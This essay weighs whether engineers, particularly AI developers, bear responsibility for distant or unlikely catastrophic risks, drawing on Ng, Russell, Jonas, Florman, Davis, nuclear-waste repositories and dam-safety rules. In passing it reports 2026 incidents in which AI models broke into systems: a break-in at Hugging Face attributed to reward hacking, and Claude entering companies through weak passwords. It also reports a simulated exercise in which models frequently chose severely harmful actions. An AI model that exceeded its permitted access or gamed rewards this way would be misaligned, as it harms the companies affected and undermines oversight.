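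Ng said of the Hugging Face case that "these are engineering problems to be solved", NDTV Profit reported. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers cannot control aircraft perfectly but have made them very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Some evidence supports this view. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, which is still high but a large improvement.

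The method Ng describes works when failures are survivable. Investigators can learn from an air crash because the rest of the world survives it, and the break-ins of 2026 were survivable too. Wiener's nuclear example was about a machine that nobody could improve by trial and error. An engineer who fears that kind of catastrophe can agree with Ng about everything that happened in 2026 and still think his method does not apply to such a catastrophe. But the break-ins do not show that one is likely. No model attempted anything on that scale, and the worst damage was to a handful of companies.

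The hammer comparison is awkward for the useful-tools view. If, as Samuel assumes, people put in everything that comes out of a machine, they are the natural ones to answer for it. Many of them are engineers, so the profession bears more of the blame than it would if the computer could share it.

### Whether it is too early

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. There is a serious argument behind the remark, which became famous as a joke. Mars could one day be overcrowded, but nobody can usefully work on that now because nobody has landed there or knows what a settlement would look like. Similarly, an engineer who wrote rules for air traffic in 1880 would have produced nothing that a modern controller could use, and would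 have given up a good deal of useful work to do it.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

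The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine that November. Etzioni had criticized Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and they pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near. Bostrom based his case on how bad the consequences might be and on the need to start well in advance. Etzioni's survey categories were also too broad to settle much, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 26 years gave the same answer as one who expected it in 500.

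In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested that a better Mars comparison would be a project to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe. His criticism of the original comparison seems right, since AI companies are openly trying to build the systems in question and nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell also liked to recall that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Less than twelve years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

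The danger of waiting depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that making a technology safe takes 15 years of work, and that the technology is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 45 years from now. The chance of arrival is then 2.5% in each of those 40 years. If work starts today, it ends in year 15, and the technology has a 25% chance of arriving between years 5 and 15, before people are prepared. If work starts ten years later, it ends in year 25, and the chance of being unprepared is 50%, which includes a 12.5% chance that the technology arrives before work has begun.

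This calculation assumes that a year of early work is worth as much as a year of later work, which is exactly what Ng's argument denies. The assumption is easy to relax:

| When work starts | Value of a year's work in the first ten years | Year the work ends | Chance of being unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Same as a later year | 15 | 25% |
| Now | Half a later year | 20 | 37.5% |
| Now | Nothing | 25 | 50% |
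| In ten years | No early work | 25 | 50% |

Starting early helps if early work has any value at all, but it may not help enough to justify the useful work given up. If the technology could not arrive for at least 30 years, waiting ten years would not reduce the chance of being ready. A person can therefore defend waiting by showing that early work is nearly useless, that the technology is certainly far off, or that a reliable signal will come at least 15 years ahead. In the case of the atomic bomb, only twelve years passed between the idea and the weapon.

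Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, offers some evidence about the value of early work on AI. OpenAI names it as a primary driver of the Hugging Face break-in and illustrates it with a program from about a decade earlier that played a boat-racing game and kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Wiener had described something very like this problem in 1960, and researchers had identified it in a toy system about ten years before the break-in, but they had not solved it by 2026. Early work on it was clearly worth something, but perhaps less than the same effort would be worth now that the systems exist.

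Forecasts support either side less than people tend to claim. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly four decades. Wiener reported more cautiously that some of his friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and one did in 1983. Estimates in later surveys of AI researchers have varied a good deal. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when the researchers were asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. People who say that experts think the danger is far off, or that experts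 agree it is close, are relying on estimates that change with the wording of the question.

By 2026 some people who build these systems were talking about much shorter periods. NDTV Profit reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that September and said that people building AI believed it could kill all humans by the end of the decade, according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities partly because he saw early signs of AI helping to build its own successors. Other experts think all of this is badly wrong. Still, an engineer who worries about a danger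 twenty years away is no longer looking further ahead than her colleagues, some of whom would expect it sooner.

Ng's position has changed. His Mars remark was about timing, and he allowed that the problem might be real one day. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that warnings of extinction were science fiction, and he repeated the claim in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. The next month he said that talk of wiping out humanity was ridiculous "because technology just doesn't work that way". In these recent statements he denies that extinction is a plausible outcome at all, so shorter timelines do not refute his position. It needs a different kind of support, and the aviation comparison he offers works only for failures that people survive.

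### Whether distant risks draw attention from present ones

In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied on the website of the research group fast.ai. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. If so, they argued, the harms AI was already causing should come first, because people could start reducing them at once. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling present AI. They noted that the industry leaders who had signed were well placed to gain power from the rules they were asking for.

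The case also rests on present benefits. Etzioni complained in 2016 that gloomy predictions left out the medical errors and car accidents that AI might prevent. If a useful system would save a thousand lives a year, an engineer who delays it by a year to study a remote danger has to weigh a thousand deaths against whatever she finds. Estimates of the lives saved are also usually much more reliable than estimates of catastrophic risk.

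Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After someone invents a method, companies have to build products on it and organizations have to change how they work. The last step takes longest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories. If AI spreads at that pace, ordinary institutions will have time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust policies designed around a speculative catastrophe. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that help against many kinds of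 trouble, such as better computer security. Their view is compatible with that of the engineer and essayist Samuel Florman, who thought the public, not engineers, should decide which risks to accept.

That July, Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI was already spreading much faster than the essay claimed, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun using it without waiting for their institutions to approve. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the forecasting group published a joint essay agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology for now, that nobody had worked out how to make it reliably pursue the right goals, and that it should not control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

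The break-ins of 2026 expose a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Hospitals and banks can take twenty years to trust a new system, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was for OpenAI's internal use only. Buyers' caution offers no protection from incidents during a developer's own tests. However, the break-ins support Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. In the cases that Anthropic described in July, Claude mostly got in through weak passwords and similarly basic faults, and better security at the target companies would have kept it out.

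The claim that one risk distracts from another is partly psychological, and researchers have tested it. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to human survival and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about survival made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. A 2023 study by Matthew Sisco and colleagues found little sign that worry about COVID-19 had displaced worry about climate change, but public attention to climate change did fall as attention to the pandemic rose.

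So people seem to take on new concerns more easily than they can pay attention to more things. Neither study measured money or working time, where the trade-off is simple. An engineer who spends a month studying a distant danger cannot spend that month fixing a biased hiring tool, though she might not have worked on the tool anyway. Most engineers at AI companies work on products, so time for distant risks would probably come mainly out of product work. Some work also addresses both present and distant risks. Isolating test machines from the internet and watching what models do on them would have prevented break-ins in 2026, and people who fear a far worse escape want the same precautions.

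Ng questions the companies' motives more forcefully than fast.ai did, arguing that they talk up the danger to get publicity, impress investors, and persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with theirs. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reported that the investor Steve Eisman also thinks the companies are trying to manufacture a crisis. These motives are a decent reason to discount what an AI company's executives say about its rivals, but a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because the other side has interests too. Jensen Huang, who opposes a broad slowdown, runs the company that sells most of the chips. Nor do these motives explain some of the warnings well. Coxon gave up a job to make his, and the academic David Krueger told The Indian Express that he wants an indefinite moratorium on frontier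 AI, which would be ruinous for the companies that are supposed to benefit from the fear.

For the engineer with the one-in-a-hundred worry, the distraction argument is strongest against a duty to avert, which could take up years that she would otherwise spend on something useful. It is much weaker against a duty to warn, because a memo to her manager would take her an afternoon and would not delay a system that might save a thousand lives a year.

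## The case that neglecting long-run risk is a choice engineers answer for

An engineer who sends her manager a memo about a distant danger and then returns to work is still helping to build the thing she warned about. Supporters of the long-run-duty view think this gives her obligations that a bystander would not have. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers create the hazard.
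2. They know more about it than almost anyone else.
3. They can still change the design.
4. They therefore answer for any dangers they leave unexamined.

*Designing the Future* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2015) collects versions of this argument from engineers and ethicists. Sujata Bhatia, a biomedical engineer then at Harvard, said that no one understands a technology's potential for misuse better than the engineer who designs it. She and the philosopher John Kaag had written that engineers who neglect the long-term effects of their inventions "share the culpability" if the machines later harm the public.

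The premise about knowledge is only partly true. An engineer knows how her system works, but she may know little about how hospitals or armies will use it in twenty years. Technical experts can also be too confident, and Mitcham cites the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's argument that they persistently underestimate risk. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check engineers' judgments, but they can do so only if someone has described the system to them.

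The premise about control fits a design team better than it fits most of the team's members. As for creating the hazard, Whitbeck (2004) holds in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that a person who causes a situation usually bears some moral responsibility for dealing with it. "Usually" and "some" leave much open, including how to divide that responsibility within a large team.

### When failing to check is blameworthy

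Most omissions are nobody's fault. Millions of people failed to check the brakes on a particular car this morning, but only the mechanic who serviced it did anything wrong. He had a reason to check that other people lacked, could have done it easily, and ought to have known that it mattered. *Social Responsibility for Public Safety* applies similar tests to engineers, using John Whelan's work on rescue. Whelan thinks there is no duty to aid, but that some failures to aid deserve very serious moral criticism, depending on what people knew and whether they could have helped.

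The mechanic's failure was also more than an omission, because he gave the car back. Failing to look at the road is an omission, but it becomes part of a dangerous act when someone is driving. Similarly, an engineer who builds a powerful system without examining its dangers is acting, not just omitting to think. A bicycle designer who never thinks about AI is only omitting to do so, and this argument gives her no duty to start. It applies to people who contribute to the hazard, a much smaller group than the whole profession.

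*Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, from a casebook on American injury law, covers a lawsuit over a sexual assault at a New Hampshire apartment complex. The court began from the principle that everyone must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk. It decided in 1993 that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, but may acquire one if they are responsible for a known defect that foreseeably makes an attack more likely. An engineer whose system would make an attack easier is in a similar position to a landlord responsible for such a defect.

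Limiting the duty to "known" risks could reward people for not looking. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know of the danger, but would have if he had read a recent medical journal. His ignorance is a poor excuse because he was at fault for being ignorant. Smith also asked whether he is any worse than a doctor who skipped the same journal but happened never to treat such a patient. If the fault lies in not looking, an engineer can be at fault today even if the catastrophe never comes, or comes after she has retired.

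The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. In the English case of Rylands v Fletcher (1868), water from a new reservoir burst through abandoned shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* explains that the reservoir's owner had to pay, although he had not known about the shafts, because raising water above its natural level was a hazard in itself. But this kind of liability settles who pays, not who is to blame, and nobody could pay for the deaths of a million people. The House of Lords also narrowed the rule in December 1993, when it excused a tannery whose spilled solvent had seeped into a distant water supply, because nobody could have foreseen that damage when the spills occurred.

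### Jonas on power and future people

Hans Jonas gave the argument its widest form in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He argued that earlier moral thinkers assumed human actions had a short reach. People could wrong their neighbours but not damage the sea or end the species. A decent person therefore needed no expert knowledge to act well, and nobody blamed him for remote effects he did not intend. But the effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the planet and often cannot be undone. Jonas concluded that responsibility must now extend as far as power does.

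Hans Jonas developed the case in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. His model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn. The baby has done nothing to earn care and cannot return it, but the parent has an obligation because the baby is vulnerable and in the parent's power. Future people are in a similar position. They can't vote or sue, and Jonas observed that by the time they can complain, the people at fault will be gone.

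Jonas's central rule is that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". It follows that anyone who builds powerful technology has a "prime duty" to find out about its remote effects. Their ignorance of those effects is itself a reason for restraint, since people's ability to build will always exceed their ability to predict. Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", which Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, explains as giving disproportionate attention to the worst possible outcomes. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that he thought it unjust to mock people whose warnings did not come true, because the purpose of predicting doom is to prevent it.

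Jonas admitted that the foundation of this argument is shaky. He saw no contradiction in wanting present people to flourish and humanity to end afterwards, so Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could will a rule for everyone does not forbid it. He thought the obligation needed a basis in metaphysics, and wrote in 1972 that he was stuck there. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a thesis on his later attempt to provide one, concludes that the attempt is untenable as it stands but that a repaired argument can succeed.

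Moreta Reyes also raises a puzzle about distant generations, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A major choice about energy, for example, changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. People living in a ruined climate two centuries from now could not say that the choice had left them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Parfit's answer was that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. The engineer with the one-in-a-hundred worry can avoid both difficulties, because most of the people her system might kill in twenty years are already alive, so an ordinary duty not to kill people covers them.

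Jonas's argument gives less support to the claim that an individual engineer has this duty. He wrote that his rule "addresses itself to public policy rather than private conduct", because humanity's power to ruin the future is collective. His two models of responsibility were the parent and the statesman. His argument extends to engineers only if we add that statesmen can't regulate a danger they haven't heard of, and that engineers are often the first to see it. It then supports a duty to investigate and to warn, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should leave the project.

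### Acting before the effects are clear

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why engineers and governments so often act too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. Once the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. McCarthy describes much the same problem in *Ethics and technology stewardship*, written for the Royal Academy of Engineering. She warns that far-reaching consequences may emerge only after large-scale adoption, when they are hard to reverse, and concludes that engineers have a duty to think through distant effects in advance.

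This dilemma is more serious in some cases than in others, as two inventions by the American engineer Thomas Midgley illustrate. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Lead was a well-known poison, and several workers died making the additive. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the harm. He was right, and the United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996.

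In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues developed Freon, a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. No competent person could then have predicted its effect on the ozone layer, which scientists worked out only in 1974. Mitcham recounts that chemical engineers later designed a substitute, though the switch required an international agreement in 1987. Under the argument from neglect, Midgley is to blame for leaded gasoline but not for Freon. Henderson's warning also suggests that when people say "the effects were unknown", sometimes somebody did know and the people in charge did not listen.

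Collingridge's own remedy relied less on prediction than on keeping mistakes correctable. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to fix. An engineer can follow this advice even if she can't forecast anything. She can release a system to a few users before everyone else, or make sure a hospital can go back to its old procedure if the new one fails. But the remedy doesn't help with a harm that would be complete before anyone could correct it.

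### Care in proportion to the possible harm

The philosopher Kenneth Alpern offered a simpler basis for the duty in 1983. He started from the widely accepted principle that everyone should take due care not to contribute to significantly harming others. Due care includes finding out what harm one's actions might do, taking precautions, and being willing to make sacrifices to make harm less likely. Alpern added that people owe more care when they could cause greater harm or would play a more critical part in causing it. Someone carrying a loaded gun through a crowd has to be more careful than someone carrying an umbrella. Engineers can often contribute to very great harm, so they owe more care than most people.

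This argument bases the duty on what an engineer could do to people, so the duty extends to anyone with the same power. That includes programmers who do not regard themselves as engineers, whatever their professional codes contain. The argument therefore does not quite establish a professional obligation.

Stuart Russell comes closer to arguing for a professional obligation. He often points out that civil engineers talk about "building bridges", not "building bridges that don't fall down". By the same reasoning, an AI system that its makers cannot control is badly made, and making it controllable is part of the job. An AI developer who left safety to ethicists would be like a bridge designer who left someone else to worry about collapse.

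Whitbeck describes how engineers once asked mainly whether a device was safe in its intended use, and later learned to ask about likely accidents, common misuse and tempting shortcuts in maintenance. An American Airlines DC-10 crashed in 1979 because time-saving maintenance had cracked a part. Engineers also had to learn how machines interact. One hospital patient died because a janitor plugged in a faulty vacuum cleaner in the next room, which sent current through the wiring to two medical devices attached to the patient. In each case, engineers' responsibility expanded after an accident made a new kind of harm foreseeable. Whitbeck asks when the effects of an accident might be too great for engineers to learn this way.

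Russell's comparison applies much better to an AI system that fails or escapes control than to slow changes in how people work or vote. A bridge designer answers for a collapse, but hardly anyone would hold her responsible for the suburbs that grow up on the far bank.

### Conscience and law

Samuel Florman thought arguments like these put too much weight on private judgment. In *Moral Blueprints* (1978) he compared engineers to lawyers. He argued that every legitimate business, government agency and citizens' group should be able to get engineering advice, so engineers will sometimes work for causes they do not believe in. In his view, they owe their clients competence and integrity, and the public decides through its laws which risks to accept. Conscientious engineers also disagree. If one refuses to work on nuclear plants and another on coal plants, a country's power supply could depend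 on who happened to get which job.

*Quotes from the Works of Samuel C. Florman*, a selection on his website, includes a warning that engineers who once put unthinking faith in "efficiency" might now do the same with "social responsibility". Florman also observed that citizens have never asked for safety to come first whatever the cost. But the Los Angeles Times' *An Engineer Extols Virtues of a Humanistic Outlook* quotes him as writing that engineers should "of course" follow conscience, and "also of course" subordinate their personal views to democratic order. He acknowledges the conflict there but doesn't say what engineers should do when the two clash.

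One of Florman's reasons was that engineers have little power, since they do not make the laws or have the money. Alpern thought this kind of defence misunderstood control. An engineer may have no say over whether her company uses a dangerous design, but the company cannot use it until engineers produce and submit it. If they refused, the harm could not happen. (Whether someone else would then submit it is a separate objection.) Mitcham goes further in an article that Kaplan-Leiserson quotes, calling engineers "unacknowledged legislators" because their designs shape people's lives as much as politicians do.

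Florman's case is strongest where a legislature has examined a risk and accepted it. An engineer who then sabotaged the project would be overruling everybody else on her own authority. His case is much weaker where no law addresses the risk, because legislators may not have heard of it. Whitbeck recounts that the ethicists Michael Martin and Roland Schinzinger compared a new technology to an experimental medical treatment, which patients may accept only after doctors have explained the risks. The public needs the same kind of explanation if it is to set the rules, as Florman wanted, so his own view supports a duty to warn.

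The law can also be late. Removing lead from American road fuel took about seventy years, and Jonas argued that governments answer to people who are alive now, which is a reason to expect similar delays with other long-run risks. Until the law catches up, an engineer can respect Florman's point by leaving the public able to decide later. She could reasonably refuse to help make a system impossible to withdraw while accepting that voters might eventually choose to keep it.

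### Whether the duty asks too much

Engineers who act on their codes often face severe penalties. Herkert (2004), in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies*, lists demotion, dismissal and blacklisting among them, and reports that many writers think it unreasonable to expect engineers to be "moral heroes". Florman agreed that a system relying on heroism is "neither stable nor efficient".

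The usual legal test of due care does not limit what an engineer has to do when the possible harm is large enough. Helmreich and Pritchard, who want to replace the test, explain in *Against the Odds* that it compares the burden of prevention with the expected harm. It does not require precautions whose burden is greater than the expected harm they would prevent. But suppose that a year of an engineer's work would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing a million people from 1% to 0.999%. That reduction would prevent ten expected deaths, so the test would probably require her to spend the year on it. If she could achieve another reduction of the same size the next year, the test would require that year's work too.

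Alpern accepted that engineers must be ready to make sacrifices, but thought society could support them through regulation, legal remedies and professional bodies willing to censure, boycott or strike. Those bodies have been timid, and Herkert recounts that IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996 and suspended it within a year. By 2001 its by-laws barred its ethics committee from advising individuals, even though under its code members were still supposed to support colleagues who followed it. *Ethics Is Not Enough* argues more generally that ethics without politics demands unrealistic heroism.

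The duty to warn an employer mostly survives this objection, since writing a memo takes little effort, although some managers punish people for it. The duty to refrain survives for smaller refusals, such as declining to approve an untested part. It weakens as refusing comes closer to meaning the loss of a livelihood, but it never disappears, because few people would accept "I needed the job" from someone who knowingly poisoned a water supply. The duty to avert survives only in a limited form. It is fair to expect engineers on a dangerous project to spend a reasonable share of their working time on making it safe, and to expect their employers to pay for that work. Giving up a career to avert a risk would be admirable but optional.

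### Whether anyone can know the long-run effects

William Wulf, then president of the US National Academy of Engineering, thought prediction was difficult for reasons beyond lack of effort. A small change to a physical structure usually has a small effect, so engineers can test a beam at several loads and trust that it will behave similarly at loads in between. In software, however, changing a single bit can change how the whole program behaves, and Wulf pointed out in *Keynote Address* (2004) that a laptop has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. In what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", several parts fail together in a way that neither designers nor operators could have anticipated. Whitbeck notes that adding safety devices may not help, because the devices can fail too.

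The engineer's worry is about a particular system and a particular way it might go wrong. It is narrower than what philosophers call cluelessness, the worry that nobody can know the very long-run effects of anything they do. The engineer's ignorance is more like Midgley's about lead than his about Freon, and she can reduce it. Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Kaplan-Leiserson that engineers "can't just give up" when no long-term effects come to mind, and should consult people outside engineering.

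This objection is strongest against the duty to refrain. Jonas treated ignorance as a reason for restraint, but Wulf replied in effect that doing nothing is also an action. His example was the Florida Everglades, which people had drained to build on. Nobody could predict all the effects of restoring them, but leaving them drained was also a choice. Ignorance favours stopping only if stopping is easier to undo than going ahead. The best version of Jonas's point is that this is often true of unreleased technologies.

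Engineers still have a duty to warn despite the cluelessness worry, because they can report that nobody knows what a system will do, which may be the most important fact about it. They also still have part of the duty to avert. Moreta Reyes answers the worry by recommending measures that would help in many possible futures. For an engineer, that could mean simplifying a system or making sure people can disconnect it.

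### From not harming to averting

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that the engineer must work on preventing the catastrophe, since that would be a positive duty to help, which may fall to someone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) face a similar difficulty in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, where they argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. The human rights behind such claims were originally the responsibility of states, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give some weight to the doubt that technologists must fulfil them.

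The objection works only for an engineer who stays out of the project. If she joins, her duty not to harm people takes work to satisfy. A driver has no general duty to repair brakes, but he has to repair his own if he wants to use the road. Similarly, an engineer who wants to release a powerful system has to make it acceptably safe first, which is a good part of the work of averting the danger.

The duty can also arise after a structure is built. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that diagonal winds put much more stress on his new Citicorp tower in New York than he had allowed for, and that its builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld. He calculated that if the power failed, a storm expected once every sixteen years could bring the building down. He told the owners, at some risk to his career, and welders strengthened the joints at night over the following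 weeks. Hardly anyone thinks he could have left the problem to the city on the grounds that his only duty was to avoid causing harm. He met a duty to avert the disaster, but people living nearby went unwarned, and the public did not learn of the danger until 1995.

His case was easier than the engineer's, since the tower was plainly his design and he knew how to fix it. She is one of many people working on her system, and perhaps none of them knows how to make it safe. She still has a stronger reason to work on making it safe than an equally skilled engineer who turned the project down.

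## How distant and how unlikely a harm can be and still create a duty

A duty to look for dangers must have limits, because an engineer who examined every conceivable harm would never finish anything. A harm might be too distant to plan for, or too unlikely to be worth examining. Engineers, physicists, regulators and judges have all had to set such limits in practice, and few of those limits exclude as many harms as one might expect.

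### How far ahead engineers can plan

Davis (2019), in *Temporal Limits on What Engineers Can Plan*, argues that engineers can plan no more than two or three generations ahead while still working as engineers. Engineers succeed by testing a design in the laboratory, then in a pilot, then in the field, and by monitoring and fixing it after release. The Brooklyn Bridge, for example, is still in use because people clean and paint its cables every few years and because engineers rearranged its carriage and train lanes to carry cars. Few works of engineering have stayed useful for even 150 years, and those few have needed this kind of care. An engineer's plan therefore assumes that later engineers will understand the work, and nobody can count on that for more than a few generations.

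The Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada was supposed to hold nuclear waste safely for at least 10,000 years. Davis sees two ways to plan for such a period and thinks neither is engineering. Planners could try to guarantee a supply of specialists by endowing a school of repository engineering for centuries and making sure its graduates found jobs. Or they could make the repository simple enough to survive the collapse of civilization. It would then resemble the Great Pyramid, which robbers broke into, more than anything engineers have built. Under their codes, engineers should stay within their competence and warn clients about projects they expect to fail, so Davis concludes that they should refuse to work on such a repository. They could instead offer to store the waste for two or three generations, so that people could retrieve it once someone found a better solution.

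The US government's safety standards for the site cover a much longer period. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose to a person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* gives the corresponding risk of fatal cancer as seven in a million a year. It also reports that environmental groups complained that 10,000 years was too short, because releases would peak after about 400,000 years. In 2004 a court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off, which conflicted with the National Academy of Sciences' advice. The revised rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), keeps the first limit and adds another, of 100 millirem a year, from then until a million years after disposal.

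EPA treated the doses calculated for a million years ahead as indicators of how well a design isolates the waste, not as predictions. It also tested how fast the calculations lose precision, using a simplified model of the site, and found that the gap between low and high estimates widened about a hundredfold between year 10,000 and the time of the highest dose. EPA argued that when estimates are this rough, the difference between 15 and 100 millirem means little, which is true but doesn't justify choosing the higher number. A better reason is that 100 millirem is also today's general US limit for members of the public exposed to a licensed nuclear operation, so the rule offers distant generations a level of protection that people accept for themselves now.

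The rule also cites a 1995 opinion from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, that permanent disposal serves later generations better than storage that needs monitoring, because later societies may neglect it. Davis has the same doubt about later societies but concludes from it that the waste should be retrievable. But his repository would need competent successors within a century, whereas a sealed one is meant to need none.

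In October 2026 Finland licensed Onkalo, a sealed repository more than 400 metres down in stable bedrock. Its builders expect it to contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). The environment minister described the responsible handling of nuclear power, including its waste, as an obligation between generations. The Finnish regulator explained in Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) that copper and iron canisters, clay and rock will each hold back the waste, so that safety does not depend on any single barrier. Davis had written in 2019 that his argument seemed to apply to Onkalo too.

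He is right that nobody can test Onkalo over anything like its intended life. But his case for refusing is stronger against creating a new hazard than against dealing with an existing one. *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the United States already has more than 95,000 metric tons of nuclear waste. Federal law still designates Yucca Mountain as the burial site, but its licensing is on hold, and Homeland Security Newswire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* describes how American policy has come to depend on temporary stores at reactor sites. Those stores need guards and inspectors for as long as they hold the waste. An engineer can judge that burying the waste is safer than leaving it there without promising that burial will succeed for 10,000 years.

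Davis also doubts that engineers should have objected to nuclear power seventy years ago, partly because they had grounds to expect a solution to the waste, such as burning it in reactors or firing it into the sun. Neither has worked out, which is probably a reason to be cautious about leaving a danger for later engineers to solve.

### What distance changes

Mitcham treats Davis's limit as a reason for restraint in engineering generally. He reasons that engineers who create risks must make sure that other engineers will be around to reduce them. If engineers refused projects whose products must work for an unreasonably long time, he suggests, this might slow the growth of dangerous powers a little. But many of the most dangerous projects have products that only need to work for a short time. A company may expect to replace an AI model within a year, and someone who engineers a pathogen may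 not need it to last at all. Because Davis's limit concerns how long a thing has to work, an engineer could respect it and still build something that kills a million people twenty years later.

The limit also does not excuse the engineer who worries about a one-in-a-hundred chance of harm. Twenty years falls within what Davis calls the middle future, which runs from ten years out to two or three generations. He thinks engineers can plan for that period if they keep revising the plan as things change. For her, that would mean revisiting her estimate every year or so and asking who will do this after she leaves.

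Economists discount future money, and Davis asks, without answering, how far engineers should discount the interests of later generations. At a rate of 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to believe. Even someone who accepts that rate cannot dismiss the engineer's case, because over twenty years her 10,000 expected deaths would still count as about 5,500. Distance in time matters more through its effect on the probability of harm. A longer delay gives other people more time to find the fault or retire the system, and it also makes a forecast more likely to be wrong.

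### Rare disasters that engineers already plan for

Engineers routinely spend money to prevent disasters that will probably never happen. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, estimates each dam's yearly chance of failure and how many people a failure would kill. Under its guidelines, the case for action grows when the chance of failure exceeds one in 10,000 a year or when expected deaths exceed 0.001 a year. Meeting the second threshold requires a lower chance of failure when more people would die. If a failure would kill 1,000 people, for example, a one in 10,000 yearly chance of failure means 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the threshold. Engineers would have to reduce the chance to one in a million a year to meet it.

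The engineer's estimate of a one per cent chance of a million deaths, spread over twenty years, comes to 500 expected deaths a year, half a million times the guideline. Nobody has adopted the guideline for anything like her system, and her figure is far rougher than a dam estimate, which draws on flood records and past failures. But even if she has overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the expected deaths would still be 500 times what dam engineers treat as grounds for action. The codes that cover whatever "might endanger" the public set no minimum probability, and any minimum drawn from dam safety practice would be too low to exclude her case.

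### Calculations about the end of the world

Physicists have had to judge dangers that, unlike a dam failure, would have left nobody to learn from them. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction between nitrogen nuclei in the air and burn the entire atmosphere. His colleagues concluded from early calculations that it would not, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

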